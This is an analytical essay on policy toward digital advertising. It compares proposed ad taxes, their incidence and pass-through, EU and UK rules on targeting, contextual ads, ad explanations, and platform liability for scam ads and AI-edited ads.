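Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a flat 50% tax on digital advertising once ad revenue passes $500 million a year, with no tax on subscriptions. They doubt that splitting companies up would help, because Facebook and Instagram would still profit from outrage as separate firms. They also expect AI to make individualised ads more profitable, which would give platforms more reason to manipulate people.

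The table compares the two taxes, assuming that the 50% applies only to revenue above the threshold.

| | Romer | Acemoglu and Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on a company with $2 billion of ad revenue | 0 | $0.75 billion |
| Tax on a company with $60 billion | $22 billion | $29.75 billion |
| Saving if the larger company splits in half | $12 billion | $0.25 billion |

Romer's steep tax rates make splitting up attractive. He calculates that a version with a top rate of 50% could raise the same $22 billion, but a split would save only $7.5 billion. Smaller companies might have less political power, but they might also show more ads, as they do in Anderson and Peitz's model.

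### How high would the tax have to be?

Suppose a platform can earn $12 a year per user from ads or $9 from subscriptions. A 20% tax on ad revenue would leave it $9.60 from ads, so it would stay with ads, but a 30% tax would leave only $8.40, so it would switch to subscriptions. The platform is indifferent between the two at a 25% tax, though this threshold can change.

| | Ad revenue per user | Tax at which the platform switches |
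|---|---|---|
| Platform bears the whole tax | $12 | 25% |
| AI raises ad revenue | $15 | 40% |
| Advertisers bear half the tax | $12 | 50% |
| Both | $15 | 80% |

Better AI therefore makes it harder to get platforms to switch to subscriptions, unless it also makes people willing to pay more for them. If platforms can pass on half the tax, even the 50% tax Acemoglu and Johnson propose would barely be enough to cause a switch in the third row.

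A tax on ad revenue that is too low to cause a switch may not reduce the number of ads. In Anderson and Coate's simplest model, a monopolist runs the number of ads that brings in the most revenue, and a 20% tax on that revenue doesn't change that number. For the very annoying ads in the model, a tax of 0.4 per ad would cut the monopolist's level from 0.5 to 0.3, the best level for society. But for mildly annoying ads, of which the monopolist already runs too few, the same tax per ad would make things worse.

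Pigou's rule, that a tax should equal the harm, gives a rough check on these rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that Facebook's ads cost the typical user about 90 cents a month. That is 6% of what Facebook earned per user in the United States and Canada, and 18% of what it earned in Europe. Annoyance alone therefore can't justify a 50% tax, and the true cost could be zero. Acemoglu and Johnson rely mainly on other harms, such as political extremism and damage to mental health, but they don't estimate how large these are per dollar of advertising.

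### The taxes that exist

Existing taxes are far too low to make a platform like the one in the example give up ads. Several countries have a digital services tax on large companies' revenue from online services. According to EMARKETER's *Meta passes 'location fees' onto businesses, raising ad costs across Europe*, the rate is 5% in Austria and Turkey, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 2% in the United Kingdom.

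The EU is considering a 3% tax of its own, on top of the national ones. It would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and over €50 million in digital revenue in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*. The Commission expects it to raise about €5.9 billion a year from online ads, marketplaces and sales of user data. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in late November that it had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But leaders discussed it at a budget summit that ended inconclusively, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). Donald Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms, and those tariffs could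 cost Europeans much more than the tax would raise.

In the United States, the main obstacle to taxing digital ads is the courts. Maryland passed the country's first digital ad tax in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. In August 2026 the state's tax court struck it down and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV (ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026)). The court found that the tax violated the Constitution and a federal law against taxing online services when similar offline ones go untaxed. It saw little difference between digital ads and billboards. Maryland's leaders expect the case to continue.

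Utah's new tax, due to start in January 2027, covers only ads that use individual data profiles to target people. Bloomberg Tax's *Big Tech Legal Fight Looming After Utah Enacts Targeted Ad Tax* (2026) gives the rate as 4.7%, while KPMG (2026) puts it at 4.85%. A company could avoid the tax by dropping the profiles, but at 4.85% that would save money only if ads without profiles earned at least 95% as much. Companies that get less than half their revenue from targeted ads are exempt, so Amazon would not have to pay.

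Some supporters of ad taxes argue more modestly that states should tax ads simply because they tax most other things. ITEP's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* estimates that the states without such taxes could together raise $16 billion to $27 billion a year. That revenue could pay for schools even if the tax didn't reduce the number of ads.

### Who really pays

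Meta announced that from July 2026 it would add European digital taxes to advertisers' bills as "location fees". Google already adds similar surcharges, and those in France and Italy will rise to 3% in January 2027 (Jarboe, 2026, *Google Ads Surcharges Rise To 3% In France And Italy*).

Who bears the cost depends on how advertisers respond, not on who is billed. Suppose a French shop will pay at most €1.03 for a click. With a 3% fee on top, it should bid at most €1.00. If every bidder adjusts the same way and the number of ad slots stays the same, advertisers pay as much in total as before and Meta receives about 3% less. But many advertisers may not adjust, particularly if they leave the bidding to Meta's software. Others may move their spending abroad, which would change ad prices there. After several countries raised the corporate tax on Facebook, ad prices changed considerably, with substantial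 effects across borders, according to *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market* (2025).

The clearest evidence that customers can end up paying for digital services taxes comes from Amazon's marketplace. *Navigating the Amazon* (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) found that Amazon raised sellers' fees by about half the amount of the taxes, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. The paper concludes that big digital firms bear only a small part of the tax, although on these figures Amazon seems to have absorbed about half of it. Amazon sets these fees itself, so the result may not apply to ads sold by auction.

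### Would people be better off paying for Facebook?

An ad tax that works would replace ads with subscriptions, and in simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, that change left users worse off. The researchers based the simulations on how each participant in their browser-extension experiment would respond to fewer or less relevant ads. When people could choose between ads and a subscription, only about 17% paid, so overall profits and consumer surplus barely changed.

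Subscriptions do badly in the simulations because some people leave when they have to pay, and their friends then have less reason to stay. How many leave depends on how much people would pay to keep Facebook. The experiment measured how much they wanted in exchange for giving it up, and the researchers estimated that they would pay 5% of that amount to keep it. A woman who wants $30 to leave for a month would therefore pay only $1.50 to stay, and would quit if the fee were $2. If the right figure were 20%, she would pay up to $6 and keep her account. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay for it, but the true gap could be far from the twentyfold one assumed here.

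The simulations hold the quality of posts fixed, so they also don't test Acemoglu and Johnson's main argument that subscriptions would change what platforms show people. If better posts made Facebook worth $2 a month more to everyone, subscriptions might be the better option.

People with little money could lose the most from a switch to subscriptions. In the earlier example, the $9 per user might come from half of users paying $18 each while the other half leave. A 30% tax would then remove all the ads, raise no money and leave half the users without access. The platform could keep those users by offering a cheaper plan with ads, but they would see the ads the tax was supposed to remove.

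### What Europe restricts

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using profiles to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be under 18. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. These rules address harms that a tax on all ads would not single out. Such a tax would apply equally to a diet-pill ad aimed at a girl with an eating disorder, which could do her serious harm, and a running-shoe ad aimed at a runner, which might be useful.

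The ban on sensitive data is harder to enforce when AI chooses the ads. A model can learn that people who read certain posts buy pregnancy tests, and use that pattern to choose ads without anyone labelling a woman as pregnant. The ICO expects companies to understand which inferences influence their choice of ads and whether any involve sensitive data. This could be difficult when a model condenses thousands of clicks into a list of numbers.

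For adults' other data, the EU relies mostly on consent. In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalised ads or pay for a version without ads, a model known as "consent or pay". In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, because people who refused consent had no equivalent service that used less of their data. By then Meta had cut the web price from €9.99 to €5.99 a month and added a free option with ads that were less personalised, some of which people couldn't skip for a few seconds. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026, and said it would then gather evidence on how this worked.

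The €5.99 price helps explain why few people would pay. If the harm from ads is worth around 90 cents a month to the typical user, that price is too high unless she also cares a lot about privacy. But the free alternative may annoy people more than targeted ads would, because they can't skip its ads.

Consent also leaves the data externality in place. If Bea pays for privacy and her sister Ana accepts tracking, the platform can still use Ana's data to make guesses about Bea. Decorrelation, which removes what one person's data reveal about another, would address this directly, but it requires a mediator people trust with their data.

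### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the bans on targeting children and using sensitive data to businesses that aren't online platforms. It would also ban companies from using profiles to set personal prices that are likely to harm people they know to be minors or vulnerable. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

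EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the targeting rules are narrower than the headlines suggest. A company has to know "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, and it doesn't have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out who is a minor. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on ads omits it. That ban would have come closest to addressing the manipulation in Acemoglu and colleagues' models. Without it, a company could still target people who tend to gamble when they are lonely, unless another rule prohibits it.

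One possible remedy is the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act's general ban on online designs that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It is less clear whether the law would protect people who shop through AI agents, because a rule about screen design is of limited use to someone whose agent never shows them the screen. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this question among those that still need careful study.

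### What limits on targeting cost

Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues ran a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram to measure what advertisers would lose if Meta couldn't use data from other websites and apps to deliver their ads. For a typical advertiser, the cost of gaining a customer would rise by about a third, and small advertisers would lose the most. For example, a shop that earns $45 from each new customer and spends $40 on ads to gain one would have to stop advertising if that cost rose to $53.

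A ban that applied to everyone would probably cost advertisers less than this. If all ads became less effective, advertisers would bid less for them, and Meta would bear part of the loss. Shoppers might lose or gain, depending on whether the shops that stopped advertising had been offering good value.

Moradi and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that the industry's economic case against regulation is poorly supported. Most studies that find harm look at short-term costs to particular businesses. Over longer periods, online services have tended to adapt, and the researchers found that recent privacy rules had not meaningfully reduced the supply of free products. They also see growing evidence that limits on tracking can benefit consumers, such as the fall in fraud complaints after Apple restricted tracking on iPhones. But they acknowledge that there is remarkably little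 evidence on how the benefits of targeted ads are divided between merchants, publishers and consumers. Their review therefore makes a better case that moderate limits would have manageable economic costs than that a complete ban would.

The public favours limits, at least in surveys. In a 2019 Pew survey cited by Moradi and colleagues, 81% of Americans said the risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits. But people in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment eventually spent less time on Facebook when their ads weren't targeted. The same person might like relevant ads and dislike what companies do to produce them.

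### Ads that fit the page

Contextual ads are meant to be relevant without tracking. They are based on what someone is looking at, so an ad for walking boots might appear beside an article about the Alps. Language models could improve these ads by matching them to an article's meaning instead of just its keywords.

The University of Kansas's *Effective advertising without spying* describes four experiments by Vaibhav Diwanji on AI-selected contextual ads, each with more than 300 people. Ads that people saw as fitting the page held their attention better and seemed more valuable to them. Ads within an article did better than ads at the side, and animated ads did better than still ones. Responses were stronger for products that people think hard about, such as cars and health insurance.

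Diwanji argues that advertisers don't have to choose between relevance and privacy. The experiments only partly support this, because they compared contextual ads with each other and not with ads based on tracking. If contextual ads are half as profitable, platforms may make up the difference by showing more of them, or by putting animated ads in the middle of articles. Users would then give up less data but more attention. Relying on contextual ads would be much easier for sites about cars or travel than for newspapers reporting on a war, because few companies want to advertise beside war coverage.

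Context can also be very personal. An article about debt reveals little about its reader, who may be a student writing an essay. But an ad based on someone's chatbot conversation about their own debts uses facts they might not have told their family. A rule that allowed all contextual ads would suit newspapers but give the companies that run chatbots a great deal of freedom.

### Does it help to explain an ad?

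Many online ads carry a small button that leads to an explanation of why the person is seeing them. These explanations cost little and leave people free to decide, so they appeal to both companies and regulators. *Consumers, oblivious of being targeted, find online ads helpful* (Tutella, 2026) describes a test of these explanations by Sangwook Lee, S. Shyam Sundar and Yongnam Jung. They asked 345 people to visit an online shop selling tote bags and then three other websites. Ads for tote bags appeared on none, one, two or all three of those websites, depending on the group. Half the people in each group also saw a button above the ads that led to an explanation.

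People found persistent ads more helpful and said they were more likely to click on them, although the most persistent ads also made them feel watched. The button increased that feeling, especially among people whom the tote bag ads had not followed. A useful explanation would worry people whose data the advertiser had used and reassure the others. In this study, the button seems to have worked more like a general reminder that companies track people, which would penalise advertisers that do little tracking.

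The websites were invented, nobody bought anything and each of the eight groups had only about 43 people, so the study can't show whether explanations lead to better purchases. The researchers suggest pairing the button with controls that let people choose which ads they see. That would let someone who has just learned that an ad is following her do something about it. The Kindle experiment showed that labels do little to weaken a persuasive chatbot's advice, and participants couldn't turn the persuasion off.

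The ICO says that under existing UK law, people need to be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompts, earlier conversations or inferred interests affect it. It also expects automated systems to pass on people's choices, including withdrawn consent, to every company involved. For example, a woman who turns off personalised ads after a miscarriage shouldn't have to tell each advertiser separately.

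### Making someone pay for bad ads

A tax on ad revenue costs the platform the same per dollar whether the ad is a scam or honest, but liability can be more selective. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each showing of a scam ad pays the platform 10 cents and costs viewers 20 cents on average, and that an honest ad in its place would pay 8 cents. The platform would lose only 2 cents per showing by replacing the scam ad, so it would do so if it had to repay just over a tenth of victims' losses.

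Platforms don't know for certain which ads are scams. A platform in this position that was fully liable for the 20 cents would reject any ad with more than a 10% chance of being a scam, even though nine in ten ads at that threshold would be honest. If each mistaken rejection costs the seller and the platform 5 cents between them, the right threshold is 20%, so full liability would make the platform too cautious. This would mainly hurt new sellers with no track record. Even so, 10% is much closer to the right threshold than the 95% that Meta required before banning an advertiser.

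In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a limited form of liability. Platforms that know about fraudulent content and fail to remove it would have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms would also have to show that they have a licence or an exemption.

Identity checks deter scammers by making it expensive to replace a closed account. If a scammer can open an advertising account for $10 and make $200 before the platform closes it, he will keep opening accounts. If a check means he also needs a new stolen passport each time, at $250, he loses money. An honest baker goes through the check once and keeps her account for years, but she may decide it isn't worth the trouble if she only wants to spend $30 on ads. Checks won't stop scammers who hijack other people's accounts, or companies that sell bad products under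 their real names.

AI also raises the question of who should be responsible when software changes an ad. Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for edits by its AI tools, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. Meta postponed the terms to 20 November after publishers complained about another part of them, which lets Meta collect material from websites (Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*). The ICO is stricter about personal data. It says a company remains responsible when it hands a campaign to an AI agent, and needs evidence of what its suppliers do as well as their contractual promises.

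Advertisers should be responsible for what they ask the software to promote, but they can't easily catch its mistakes. If Meta's AI makes 200 versions of a shop's ad, the owner needs almost seven hours to check them at two minutes each. Meta could find a recurring error once and fix it for every shop, but it has less reason to look if its terms hold advertisers responsible for those errors.
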